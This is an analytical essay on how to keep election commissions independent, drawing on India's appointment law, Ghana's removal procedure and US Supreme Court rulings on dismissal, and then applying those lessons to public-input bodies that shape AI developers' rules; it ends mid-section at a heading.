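The president also decides how many commissioners there are. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), one government added commissioners in 1989–90 for reasons many saw as partisan, and another did so in 1993 to weaken an assertive chief commissioner. Two new commissioners can outvote one who had previously served alone.

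Anoop Baranwal, a lawyer, challenged the system in 2015, and others later filed similar petitions. The Supreme Court of India's *Anoop Baranwal v. Union of India* (2023) sets out their case. The commission settles disputes between the ruling party and its rivals, including which faction of a divided party may keep its symbol. The petitioners argued that commissioners may feel loyal to the government if it alone picks them. One petitioner proposed a five-member selection committee. The government's lawyer replied that the court would in effect be amending the constitution.

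On 2 March 2023, five judges ruled for the petitioners. They ordered the president to appoint commissioners on the recommendation of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition in the lower house and the Chief Justice of India. This arrangement was to last until Parliament passed a law.

That December, Parliament passed a new Act that kept the prime minister and the opposition leader on the selection committee but replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister chosen by the prime minister. Another committee, headed by the law minister, prepares the shortlist.

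The new panel first met in March 2024, weeks before a general election, to fill two seats. LiveLaw's *Challenge To Election Commissioners' Law* (2026) reports that Vijay Hansaria, a lawyer for the challengers, later told the court that the opposition leader asked for the shortlist on 12 March and received about 200 names the next day. Reviewing them for five minutes each would have taken almost 17 hours. By Hansaria's account, a list of six followed on 14 March, and the panel chose Gyanesh Kumar and Sukhbir Singh Sandhu the same day.

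That month, the Supreme Court refused to suspend appointments under the Act. According to LawFoyer, the court found fault with the procedure but declined to disrupt the election.

### The government's defence

Justices Dipankar Datta and Satish Chandra Sharma heard the main challenge in 2026. The government's lawyers gave their fullest defence on 30 July, in a hearing covered by Supreme Court Observer's *ECI Appointments Act, 2023*. They argued that the court's own panel was only a stopgap, which Parliament was free to replace. They also argued that judges should not strike down a law because they would have designed it differently, or assume that a prime minister would abuse a majority on the panel. They said that anyone who believed the commission had lost its independence should prove it with facts.

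The strongest part of this defence is that Parliament is free to choose what kind of law to pass. Lokmat Times reported that the two judges themselves said in May that the 2023 judgment did not require any particular kind. There is also some evidence that commissioners chosen by the government will not necessarily obey it. Sandhu, one of the two people chosen in March 2024, later recorded objections to decisions taken in the commission's name during the dispute over the voter rolls.

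The demand for proof is less convincing. Improper influence usually happens in private, and rules against conflicts of interest exist partly so that nobody has to prove it afterwards. A judge steps aside from a relative's case without anyone having to show that the judge would be biased. Datta made a similar point when he told the government that the court was asking whether the selection looked fair, not whether the prime minister could be trusted.

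Datta also asked why Parliament had kept the chief justice on the panels that choose the director of the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigation agency, and the members of the Lokpal, an anti-corruption body. The question weakens the government's case, but there is also reason not to expect too much from including the chief justice. The chief justice helps to choose the CBI's director, yet opposition parties still regularly accuse the agency of serving the government.

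### A split court

The judges first had to decide how many judges should hear the case. India's constitution requires at least five for any case that raises a substantial question about its meaning. The government asked for a five-judge bench. The petitioners objected that it had done so only after the court had listed the case for the 28th time, and that the request would cause further delay.

On 23 September 2026, the two judges disagreed. Datta thought they could decide the case themselves. According to Prokerala's *CEC, ECs appointment law* (2026), he reasoned that the 2023 judgment had already established that the government must not have exclusive control over appointments, so they only had to apply that principle to the new law. He accepted that Parliament did not have to include the chief justice. But he thought a minister chosen by the prime minister could not be expected to defy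 him, especially since cabinet members must support the government's collective decisions. Choudhury, in *Supreme Court delivers split verdict on Centre's demand*, adds that Datta thought the commission must both be and appear independent.

Sharma agreed that the 2023 judgment was binding but did not think it settled whether Parliament could leave a neutral person off the selection panel. No earlier case had decided this, so he thought five judges should decide it.

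Sharma's reading seems safer. The 2023 judgment condemned the earlier practice, in which the government chose commissioners alone. Under the Act, the opposition leader attends the meeting, sees the names and can object publicly, although the government can always win the vote. Whether that still counts as exclusive control is an open question that the earlier judges did not have to answer. But Datta was right to worry about asking five judges to answer every such question. Both complained that cases sent to larger benches can wait for years, and they asked the chief justice to consider a permanent five-judge bench.

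The petitioners then tried to have the split decision recalled, alleging that Sharma had a conflict of interest. On 20 November, a bench led by Chief Justice Surya Kant refused to schedule a separate hearing on the request and left it to the five judges (The Pioneer, *SC declines plea for separate hearing on recall of split verdict*, 2026). Justice M. M. Sundresh leads the new five-judge bench (Mohanty, *SC forms 5-judge Constitution Bench to hear challenge to EC appointments law*, 2026). On 8 December, that bench rejected the recall request and asked for written arguments within two weeks (The New Indian Express, *Five-judge SC bench to hear challenge to 2023 law*, 2026). It will hear the case from day to day starting on 19 January 2027 (Hindustan Times, *SC rejects challenge to constitution of larger bench*, 2026).

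If the court strikes down the selection panel, it will have to decide who chooses commissioners until Parliament passes another law. The 2023 panel is the obvious temporary replacement, but restoring it would mean that the chief justice again helps select officials whose decisions the court reviews.

### Counting the votes

On India's present panel, the prime minister, a cabinet minister and the opposition leader each have one vote. The opposition leader's vote can change the outcome only when the other two disagree, so it has no effect if the minister always votes with the prime minister.

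With the chief justice in the minister's place, the prime minister needs the vote of either the opposition leader or the chief justice. When the two politicians disagree, the chief justice decides. This prevents the government from choosing alone but gives a great deal of power to one unelected person.

In May, Datta also raised the idea of letting two thirds of a joint sitting of Parliament name the third member, LiveLaw reports. The two houses have 788 members at full strength, so this would take 526 votes. A government with a bare majority in each house would have 395 and need 131 more. Everyone on the panel would then be a politician or someone politicians had agreed on, with no judge involved.

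A legislature can also choose the commissioners directly by a supermajority, meaning a threshold well above half. In a chamber of 500, two thirds is 334 votes, because 333 falls just short. A governing party with 275 seats therefore needs 59 votes from others. This table gives the figures for different thresholds, assuming that every member votes:

| Majority required | Votes needed | Votes a party with 275 seats needs from others | Members who can block an appointment |
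|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 251 | 0 | 250 |
| Three fifths | 300 | 25 | 201 |
| Two thirds | 334 | 59 | 167 |
| Three quarters | 375 | 100 | 126 |

The 59 votes do not have to come from the opposition. If a reliable ally has 60 seats, the government has 335 votes and can act without consulting anyone else. Morena's coalition in Mexico is in that position now, and Hungary's governing parties used to be.

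A supermajority rule may force the government to bargain with only some of its opponents. In 2003, the PRI held 45% of the seats in Mexico's lower house and the PAN 30%. Together they had more than two thirds, so they could choose commissioners without the PRD, which had 19%. The PRD would have had a veto only if the threshold had been above 81%. In 1996, the PRI had 60% of the seats and could have passed a list with the PAN's help alone. The PRD got its nominees that year because the parties had agreed to include it, but the two-thirds rule did not require them to do so again.

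A supermajority requirement also tends to produce members with party sponsors, as it did in Mexico. Parties whose votes are needed will ask for something in return, and a seat is the easiest thing to offer. A country that wants neutral experts will need other safeguards, such as a ban on recent party officials or a public examination of the candidates.

### Deadlock and how to break it

Any rule that lets the opposition block a bad appointment also lets it block a good one. In the chamber of 500, 167 members can keep the seats empty by rejecting every candidate. A different kind of stalemate left seats empty in Kenya for more than two years. Even a full commission can deadlock if its members split evenly. Joseph recommends an odd number of members, which prevents ties when everyone votes, but absences and abstentions can still cause them.

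Giving someone a casting vote can break ties, but the parties will then want to control that person. In Ohio, each county elections board has two Democrats and two Republicans. When they tie, the secretary of state decides. That official is elected as a partisan, so one party settles the boards' most bitter disagreements.

Deadlocked appointments are harder to resolve because the rule for breaking a deadlock affects how the parties bargain beforehand. If one side prefers the outcome that rule would produce, it has no reason to reach an agreement.

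The simplest remedy for deadlock is to lower the threshold after a failed vote, but lowering it to a simple majority removes the protection of the first ballot. Suppose a chamber of 500 requires two thirds on the first ballot and a simple majority on the second. A party with 275 seats can reject every compromise, wait for the second ballot and appoint whomever it likes. A three-fifths threshold on the second ballot would preserve some protection, since the party would still need 25 votes from other members.

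Another option is to let a court decide. Venezuela's Supreme Court appointed members of the electoral council in 2014, after the National Assembly failed to reach the required two-thirds majority. The court was friendly to the government, so the ruling party had little reason to compromise with the opposition. A court can break a deadlock fairly only if both sides are unsure whom it will choose.

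Choosing commissioners by lottery creates that uncertainty by design. When Mexico's deputies failed to agree on four members of the National Electoral Institute, including its president, in March 2023, they drew the names by lot from shortlists of five prepared by a technical committee. Guadalupe Taddei became the institute's president this way.

Whether a lottery encourages agreement depends on the shortlist. Suppose each finalist favours either the government or the opposition. Each side considers a neutral compromise candidate 70% as good as one of its own, and an opponent's candidate worthless. If three of the five finalists favour the government, a lottery gives it a 60% chance of getting one of its own, so it will prefer the compromise. The opposition's chance is 40%, so it will prefer the compromise too. If four of the five favour the government, its chance rises to 80% and it will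 prefer the lottery. A party can therefore largely decide the outcome in advance by influencing the people who prepare the shortlist.

Two sides can also cross out names in turn, as employers and unions in the United States often do when choosing an arbitrator. If five candidates are ranked from the government's favourite to the opposition's, and each side removes the two it likes least, the middle candidate remains. The method always produces an appointment, and neither side can win by refusing to cooperate, since the other can go on crossing out names. It is harder to use with three or more parties, and if all five candidates favour the government, the opposition can only choose the least bad one.

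## What protects commissioners once they are appointed?

A government that cannot appoint the commissioners it wants can still put pressure on those in office. It can offer them another term or a better job, threaten to dismiss them, cut the commission's budget or take away its staff. Each of the usual safeguards blocks one of these methods, but the government can then try another.

### Fixed terms and later jobs

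Commissioners who hope for a second term have a reason to please whoever can grant it. A fixed, non-renewable term removes that reason. ACE's *Electoral Laws*, an undated comparison of national rules, found that commissioners serve a fixed term in 51% of countries. The law leaves the length open in another 25%. Members serve for just one election in 26 countries (14%), where those who want to serve again may feel they have to please the eventual winner.

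One-election terms are more common in less democratic countries, but this may be because rulers who want an obedient commission choose short terms. The pattern therefore does not show that longer terms would make their commissions braver. Nascimento's small positive figure for secure tenure has the same weakness, because it also comes from comparing countries.

A government can get around a ban on second terms by offering a promotion. India's 2023 Act forbids reappointment, but an ordinary commissioner can still become chief, as Gyanesh Kumar did in February 2025, 11 months after joining the commission. Indian commissioners also retire at 65, even if their six-year term is unfinished, so a government that wants more frequent vacancies can choose people in their early sixties.

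Members of the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) serve a single six-year term but may stay on until someone replaces them. Ellen Weintraub had stayed 18 years past the end of her term when President Trump dismissed her in 2025, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*. Even without the power to dismiss her, a president could have replaced her at any time during those years by nominating a successor whom the Senate would confirm.

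Commissioners who cannot be reappointed will eventually need other work, and they may favour the government in the hope that it will give them a job. Some countries therefore ban them from public office for a time. Mexico bars former members of its national council from party leadership, elected office and many government posts for two years. India has no such ban, and M. S. Gill, who was chief election commissioner until 2001, later became a minister in a government led by the Congress party. His appointment doesn't prove that he had favoured Congress while in office, but a ban would have spared the commission that suspicion.

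A government can wait out a two-year ban before rewarding a commissioner, or give a job to a relative instead. A ten-year ban would be harder to wait out, but it might leave only retired people willing to serve. Researchers have not yet shown that these bans change how commissioners behave. Even with detailed voting records from Mexico, they could not distinguish members who expected a reward from members who agreed with their sponsors.

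### Staggered terms

Staggered terms limit how many seats one government can fill. Suppose a commission has nine members who serve nine years each, and one seat falls vacant every year. A government that makes every appointment needs five years to appoint a majority. If the country votes every four years, the government has to win a second election before it can do so.

The length of the terms matters as well as the staggering. This table shows how long the government would need under different rules, if it took office just after the previous round of appointments:

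| Rules for a nine-member commission | When the government has chosen five members |
|---|---|
| Nine-year terms, one vacancy a year | After five years |
| Six-year terms, three vacancies every two years | After four years |
| Three-year terms, three vacancies a year | After two years |
| All terms end together | The day they end |
| Any terms, with dismissal at will | Any day it chooses |

These figures also assume that nobody leaves early. Under the rules in the top row, five members have terms that outlast the government's first four years. If each has a 5% chance of leaving each year, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will leave within four years (1 − 0.95²⁰). The government would then have its majority before the next election, so it has a reason to encourage resignations unless someone else fills the seats of members who leave early.

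There is little evidence that staggering commissioners' terms improves elections. The closest thing to a test is Hartlyn and colleagues' Latin American study, in which terms of office made no significant difference on their own.

### Dismissal for cause: Ghana

Ghana protects the chair of its Electoral Commission much as it protects senior judges. The chair can stay until retirement age, and Kwadwo Afari-Gyan, who took the post in 1993, kept it for 22 years. A president can dismiss a chair only for misbehaviour, incompetence or ill health, and only after these steps:

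1. Someone sends the president a petition, and the president passes it to the chief justice.
2. The chief justice decides whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify an investigation.
3. If there is, a committee of three judges and two people who are not lawyers investigates in private.
4. The president must follow the committee's recommendation.

In 2017, employees of Ghana's electoral commission petitioned for the removal of its chair, Charlotte Osei. President John Mahama had appointed her in 2015 and had since lost office to Nana Akufo-Addo. A committee found that Osei had broken procurement rules when awarding contracts, and Akufo-Addo dismissed her and both her deputies in June 2018.

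The procedure prevented arbitrary dismissal, and breaches of procurement law are serious. But outsiders could not follow the hearings, so they could not judge whether the penalty was fair. The removals also gave President Akufo-Addo three senior posts to fill, and he appointed Jean Mensa as chair. Even a president who had nothing to do with the petition would have benefited from its success. Letting a different institution choose the replacements would remove that benefit without protecting anyone who had broken the rules.

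Mahama returned to the presidency in January 2025, after an election that Mensa had run. In November 2025 he forwarded seven petitions against her and her deputies to the chief justice, Paul Baffoe-Bonnie, according to *Chief Justice finds no prima facie case against Electoral Commissioner, Special Prosecutor*, from Ghana's Information Services Department. The allegations included misconduct, cronyism, abuse of office and gross incompetence (Mohammed, 2026). On 26 January 2026 Baffoe-Bonnie replied that none of the petitions justified an investigation.

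The rejection is fairly good evidence that the procedure can restrain a hostile government, because Mahama himself had chosen Baffoe-Bonnie as chief justice. Mahama had removed the previous chief justice, Gertrude Torkornoo, in September 2025, after another committee investigated her.

Torkornoo's removal also suggests a way around the rules. According to JURIST's *Ghana dispatch*, when the target is the chief justice, the president appoints the investigating committee in consultation with the Council of State, an advisory body. A president who wanted to remove electoral commissioners could therefore try to replace the chief justice first. Nothing suggests that Mahama had this in mind, and the petitions against Mensa failed, but where commissioners have the same protection as judges, their security depends on how secure the judges are.

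India protects its three commissioners unequally. Parliament can remove the chief commissioner only by the difficult procedure for removing a Supreme Court judge, but the government can remove either of the other two if the chief recommends it. Commissioners who disagree with the chief, as two did repeatedly in 2026, therefore depend on him to keep their jobs.

### Dismissal at will: the United States

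The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five members with staggered seven-year terms. The law let a president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

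In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that FTC members use that power when they write binding rules, judge cases and sue companies on the government's behalf. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the court had upheld FTC members' protection from dismissal at will.

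Justice Sonia Sotomayor explains in her dissent how the other safeguards weaken once the limit on dismissal is removed. A president can evade a rule on party balance by dismissing the other party's members. Long terms no longer provide stability if the president can cut them short, and enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

The majority did not decide whether officials outside the FTC can be protected from removal, and it accepted that some bodies Congress creates may have no executive power. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

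The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is unlikely to qualify as an exception. It writes rules and can sue, and the court relied on *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the FEC, in treating the power to sue as executive. But FEC members had no written protection for the ruling to remove. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that the absence of such protection had generally not harmed the commission's independence in practice. According to Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, the commission was protected by custom. For years, presidents filling the other party's seats consulted that party's leaders in Congress and chose from their list. The custom was already fading when Trump dismissed Weintraub, and future presidents will have even less reason to respect it.

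The ruling had its first direct effect on an election body ten days later, at the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, gives grants to states and maintains the federal voter registration form. Neither party may hold more than two of its four seats, and one seat was already empty. Michigan Public's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed both Democrats and the remaining Republican resigned. The White House said the Slaughter decision gave the president the authority to dismiss commissioners. Trump had earlier ordered the commission to require proof of citizenship on the form, and judges had blocked the order. *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting* (Barrow, 2026) describes the commission as having resisted the president on this issue.

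This commission less clearly exercises executive power, since its guidelines for voting systems are voluntary and much of its work is informing and advising. The justices left that kind of case open. The immediate damage was limited. The legal scholar Turley (2026) argued in *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* that the dismissals were unlikely to make a material difference to the November midterms, because the states run most of the process and the agency still had its staff. The commission had also lacked a quorum for much of its existence.

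A president can stop a commission from acting by dismissing members, but making it act in his favour is harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. The FEC's four-vote rule already prevents one party from deciding alone, because no party may hold four seats.

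In early December 2026 the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) had two members, both Democrats. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports that a Senate committee had just approved two Republicans. If the full Senate confirms them, all four members will have to agree before the commission can penalise anyone. Trump could stop its work again by dismissing one Democrat, but he could not direct it against his opponents without a fourth vote from outside his party. He might look for a sympathetic independent, but the Senate would have to confirm that nominee.

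A paralysed commission also causes other problems. Greenwood counts a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. Executive Functions warns that the Justice Department, which answers to the president, may fill the gap with politically motivated prosecutions. Some campaign finance reformers may be less concerned about the paralysis, because the commission often deadlocked on major cases even when it had all its members.

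### Money and staff

Commissioners who are secure in their posts still need money to run an election. Reformers often recommend that the legislature, rather than a minister, set the commission's budget. ACE found that legislatures vote on the budget in 69% of countries and 84% of European ones. In most of Europe, however, the government depends on a parliamentary majority, so the same party or coalition often controls both the government and the legislature. A separately elected legislature may not protect the budget either. In Mexico, deputies cut the electoral institute's 2027 budget. A government can also approve the full amount but pay it too late for the commission to order ballot paper on time.

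Canada avoids much of this problem because Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, can draw most of the money it needs directly from public funds without an annual vote. Parliament does vote on the salaries of permanent staff. The arrangement suits a country where an election can come at short notice, but it makes overspending harder to prevent in advance.

ACE found no relationship between a country's level of democracy and whether its legislature sets the commission's budget. This is weak evidence, because democracy is not the same as clean elections and the comparison includes countries that trust their parliaments. But it suggests that a commission does not need full financial autonomy if politicians do not abuse their control of its budget.

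Commissioners also depend on staff to carry out their decisions. Many commissions borrow civil servants for elections, and an official who will soon return to a ministry has reason to avoid displeasing the minister. Indian law puts officials under the commission's control while they are on election duty, but their careers continue in the state or national administration. A commission can avoid this conflict by hiring its own permanent staff, although some of them will have less to do between elections.

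The whole commission should control its staff. If only the chair does, officials can bypass the other members, as Sandhu and Joshi complained in India.

Experienced staff are also slow to replace. Greenwood reports that the FEC estimated it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year. Civil service law protects most federal employees from arbitrary dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service warns that the reasoning in *Slaughter* may also put those protections in doubt. The studies linking a commission's capacity to better elections support keeping skilled staff, but they did not test who should hire those staff.

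### Constitution or ordinary law

If these safeguards exist only in ordinary law, a simple majority in parliament can repeal them. The legal scholar Michael Pal argues in *Electoral Management Bodies as a Fourth Branch of Government* (2016) that democracies should put independent commissions in their constitutions. According to a summary by Langford and colleagues, Pal thinks parties can more easily capture a commission created by statute, whether by making partisan appointments, denying representation to small parties and independent voters, or manipulating the length of members' terms.

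Pal gives three reasons why constitutional status should help. It puts the commission beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. It places the commission in a separate fourth branch of government, which keeps election matters away from the other branches. It also prevents politicians from intervening whenever a decision annoys them.

Canada shows both the danger Pal describes and its limits. Its constitution does not mention Elections Canada. In 2011 the governing Conservatives pleaded guilty to breaking spending limits in an earlier campaign, and in 2014 they used their majority to pass the Fair Elections Act. Joseph explains that the Act limited the agency's role in investigating irregularities and restricted what the chief electoral officer could discuss in public. It also gave future chief electoral officers a ten-year, non-renewable term, a recognised safeguard. The Conservatives lost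 the 2015 election and left office normally, and in 2018 a new government reversed most of the restrictions.

Australia's commission also rests on an ordinary law, passed in the early 1980s. Joseph thinks a country with strong democratic institutions is unlikely to abolish its commission, whatever the legal basis. He thinks it matters more whether voters and politicians treat the commission's independence as a settled rule.

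New Zealand has a partial substitute for constitutional protection. Its electoral law contains six reserved provisions, on matters such as constituency boundaries, the voting system and the minimum voting age. Parliament can change them only if 75% of all its members vote for the change or voters approve it in a referendum. In a parliament of 120 this means 90 votes, so a government with 65 seats would need 25 votes from other parties.

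The provisions protect the body that draws the boundaries, but not the Electoral Commission, which runs the elections. The clause that sets the 75% requirement is not itself reserved, so a simple majority could repeal it and then change the other provisions. Parties have respected it since the 1950s, which supports Joseph's point about settled rules.

Constitutions often provide less protection than they seem to. Many require that a commission exist but leave the details to parliament. Bangladesh's constitution lists the Election Commission's main duties but also makes them subject to ordinary laws. A party or coalition with a large enough majority can also amend the constitution, though Joseph argues that even hinting at an amendment attracts more scrutiny than changing a statute. Putting too much detail in the constitution causes a different problem, because a commission may need new rules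 quickly, for instance to regulate campaigning on social media.

In the United States, the Constitution now limits how far Congress can protect commissioners from dismissal. Congress had restricted dismissals from the Federal Trade Commission by statute, but the Supreme Court held that the restriction was unconstitutional. It could be restored only if the court reversed its ruling or the Constitution were amended, which requires the approval of 38 of the 50 states.

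Langford and colleagues found no clear benefit from constitutional independence, but this does not refute Pal, because constitutional commissions are mostly in newer democracies. A fairer test would compare similar new democracies with and without constitutional protection after a hostile party wins power.

### Who can hold a protected commission to account?

The majority in *Slaughter* saw independence itself as a problem. Roberts argued that officials the president can dismiss are accountable to him, and that he is accountable to the voters. An agency the president cannot control is often not neutral, because it becomes more obedient to Congress.

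This argument is stronger for trade policy than for elections. Voters can punish a president at the next election if his trade officials do badly, but they may not be able to if his election officials tilt that election.

Still, strong protection is dangerous when a commission is badly run. Joseph describes some powerful commissions, such as Costa Rica's, whose decisions no other branch of government can review. Staggered terms can also prolong a party's control of a commission. If a party filled all nine seats during a long period in power and then lost, its appointees would still hold five of them four years later, when the new government faced re-election.

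Critics in Ghana raised a similar complaint after the chief justice found no grounds for an investigation and the petitions against Mensa failed. One of them, Mr Arkoh, said there were "thousands of reasons" to remove her and her deputies, and suggested that Ghana was putting institutional stability ahead of accountability (Rainbow Radio, 2026).

If a country allows commissioners to be dismissed only for serious misconduct, an honest chair who runs a chaotic election can keep the job. Ghana also allows dismissal for incompetence, which solves that problem but lets any losing party allege incompetence. Requiring judges to screen complaints, as Ghana does, seems a reasonable compromise where the courts are independent.

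Other forms of accountability don't threaten commissioners' jobs. Courts can overturn unlawful decisions, and a commission can publish its reasons, its members' dissents and the results from every polling station. Legislators can also check how the commission spent its money. According to ACE, legislatures do this in only 34% of countries, about half the share in which they vote on the budget beforehand. This pattern is bad for independence, because a budget vote before the election gives politicians a way to threaten the commission, while an audit afterwards can still expose waste. However, spending checks by legislatures are less common in more democratic countries, perhaps because independent auditors do the job there.

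## Which lessons would hold for a body that collects humanity's instructions to AI?

Several AI developers have asked the public how their AI systems should behave. A public-input body is an organisation that collects such views and passes them on as instructions. Whoever runs it decides who takes part, what options they are given and how their answers are turned into a result. Election commissions have similar powers, which is why governments try to control them. An AI developer could likewise want to influence a public-input body, because the result might restrict its products.

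No existing body gives AI systems binding instructions on behalf of humanity. Developers and nonprofits have held consultations, but developers can ignore the results. The technology industry's closest equivalent to an independent election commission is Meta's Oversight Board, which mainly decides which posts stay on Facebook and Instagram.

### What exists now

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on rules already on the list or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The researchers then turned the answers into a written set of principles, or "constitution", and trained a language model to follow it, using the method in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

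That model was for research. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers removed duplicates and slightly reworded the public's principles before training, and that Anthropic used one of the clauses to train a model it released.

OpenAI ran a more international exercise in 2025. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Researchers and an AI model drafted changes to the document, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such consultations as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but this claim is weakened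 by the fact that OpenAI makes every final decision.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also runs its own consultations. Its *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which people from around the world discuss questions about AI. AI companies, governments and other partners can submit questions, and they can join as a "committed audience" by promising to take the results into account. CIP states on its website that it is funded entirely by charitable donations and does not currently accept commercial funding.

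Unlike the consultations, the Oversight Board has detailed written rules on appointments, tenure and money, though it does not collect the public's instructions. Its bylaws (2025) require Meta to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days but may reject them.

In this table, an asterisk marks an inference from who runs the project:

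| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment | Oversight Board | Global Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the organisers? | Anthropic and CIP* | OpenAI* | Trustees chosen by Meta approve members whom the board proposes | CIP* |
| Who pays? | Anthropic and CIP* | OpenAI* | Meta, through a trust | Charitable donors |
| Who can end it? | Either partner* | OpenAI* | Meta, by no longer paying* | CIP or its donors* |
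| Who writes the questions? | The organisers*, with additions from participants | OpenAI | Users and Meta submit cases, and the board chooses among them | CIP and its partners |
| Must the developer follow the result? | No | No | Yes on posts, no on policy | No |

None of the four combines broad questions with binding answers. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta, but usually on one post at a time. The consultations can cover how an AI model should treat politics or religion, but no developer has to do what the participants want.

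### Proposals for an independent administrator

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for how much power a developer, or any other authority, has handed over to a democratic process:

- Level 0: the developer decides alone.
- Level 1: a public process informs the decision, but the developer chooses when to hold it and what to ask.
- Level 2: the process produces a complete rule, which takes effect unless the developer changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
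- Level 3: the developer cannot veto the rule, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically under set conditions, for example when the developer is about to release a new model.
- Level 5: the public system also decides when and how to hold such processes.

They put Anthropic's experiment and the Oversight Board's policy opinions at level 1. The board's rulings on individual posts reach level 4. By the same definitions, OpenAI's 2025 exercise would be at level 1.

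The levels measure how much power a process has. Ovadya and colleagues assess its quality separately, by asking whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outside watchdogs can hold the developer to its promises. They warn that giving a poor process more power could bind a developer to a bad decision. Similarly, a captured electoral commission does more harm when nobody can overrule it.

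The most ambitious example from Ovadya and colleagues is a repeated public process that would feed into a developer's rules for its models. A democratic oversight body would manage the process and specialist organisations would run it. Ovadya and colleagues compare these specialists roughly to the vendors that supply election systems. The comparison understates the specialists' influence, because unlike a company that sells voting machines, they would help decide what the public is asked.

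Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, propose something closer to an election commission. They want AI companies to set up independent bodies that would rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Each body would control its own membership and have funding that the company could not take back. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause.

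Yoshino and Lemos contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust's appointees now form a majority of Anthropic's board. But trustees serve one year at a time, the trust's governing agreement is not public, and shareholders can override it. How much the short terms matter depends on who decides whether a trustee stays. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which hopes to work with AI companies, so they have a stake in the subject.

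Other proposals from 2026 are less specific. A March article in Just Security argues for several layers of scrutiny, with oversight boards, civic watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users acting together. In October the Oversight Board addressed a letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter calls for overseers who are independent of the companies, come from diverse backgrounds and do not work in isolation.

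*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four other open letters, whose signatories ranged from AI company employees to civil society organisations. All four letters treat independent oversight as essential, but the groups organised them separately and few people signed more than one.

Most of these proposals cover who should check what developers do, but not who should ask the public what it wants. Poor coordination would be a problem in asking the public too, because if five organisations held separate consultations, a developer could follow whichever result suited it.

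Nobody has tested such a body against a developer determined to get its way, so the judgments in the headings below are inferences from elections and the Oversight Board's short history.

### Formal separation alone achieves little: carries over

The Oversight Board is legally separate from Meta. A trust owns the company that pays the board's members and hires its staff, and Meta cannot edit the substance of the board's decisions. Meta needs the trustees' consent to change the article of the bylaws that describes Meta's own duties. It cannot remove a power from the board unless two thirds of the board's members agree. On paper, this protects the board better than an ordinary statute protects an election commission in a country where the government has a legislative majority.

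Meta still controls much of what the board can do. The bylaws exclude private messages, marketplace listings and everything on WhatsApp. Meta decides whether legal restrictions make a case ineligible, and it can withhold information it thinks the board does not reasonably need.

Meta also writes the policies that its Oversight Board applies. In January 2025 it changed its rules on fact-checking and moderation without the board's input. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the board's members to leave. The board could still overrule Meta on a particular post, much as an election commission can still count votes honestly while the governing party rewrites the election law.

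The board has had some influence on policy. Yoshino and Lemos report that it has issued more than 300 recommendations and that, by its own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part. That percentage counts every recommendation equally, so Meta could have reached it by accepting easy changes and rejecting the quarter that mattered most.

A public-input body can also be independent but powerless. CIP does not take the developers' money, but its findings change an AI model only if a developer decides to use them.

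### No single actor should control appointments: carries over

Meta chooses all the Oversight Board's trustees. The board's members vote on candidates for empty seats, and the trustees then have 30 days to accept or reject each one. Meta therefore cannot fill the board with loyalists unless a majority of the existing members approve them. But trustees who wanted to weaken the board could reject one candidate after another and leave seats empty. Nothing suggests they have. Letting Meta choose only a minority of the trustees would remove the risk that it could get them to block candidates.

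A public-input body also has to choose the people it consults. Selecting them by lot makes it hard for anyone to pack the group with supporters, but somebody still has to decide who is eligible. Anthropic and CIP consulted only Americans. OpenAI required its participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria biased the selection. A country's electoral law defines who may vote, and people left off the register can usually appeal. Humanity has no such register, so the organisers of a global consultation have more freedom to choose their electorate than any election commission. It is therefore especially important that no developer appoints most of the organisers.

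### Staggered terms buy time: carries over in part

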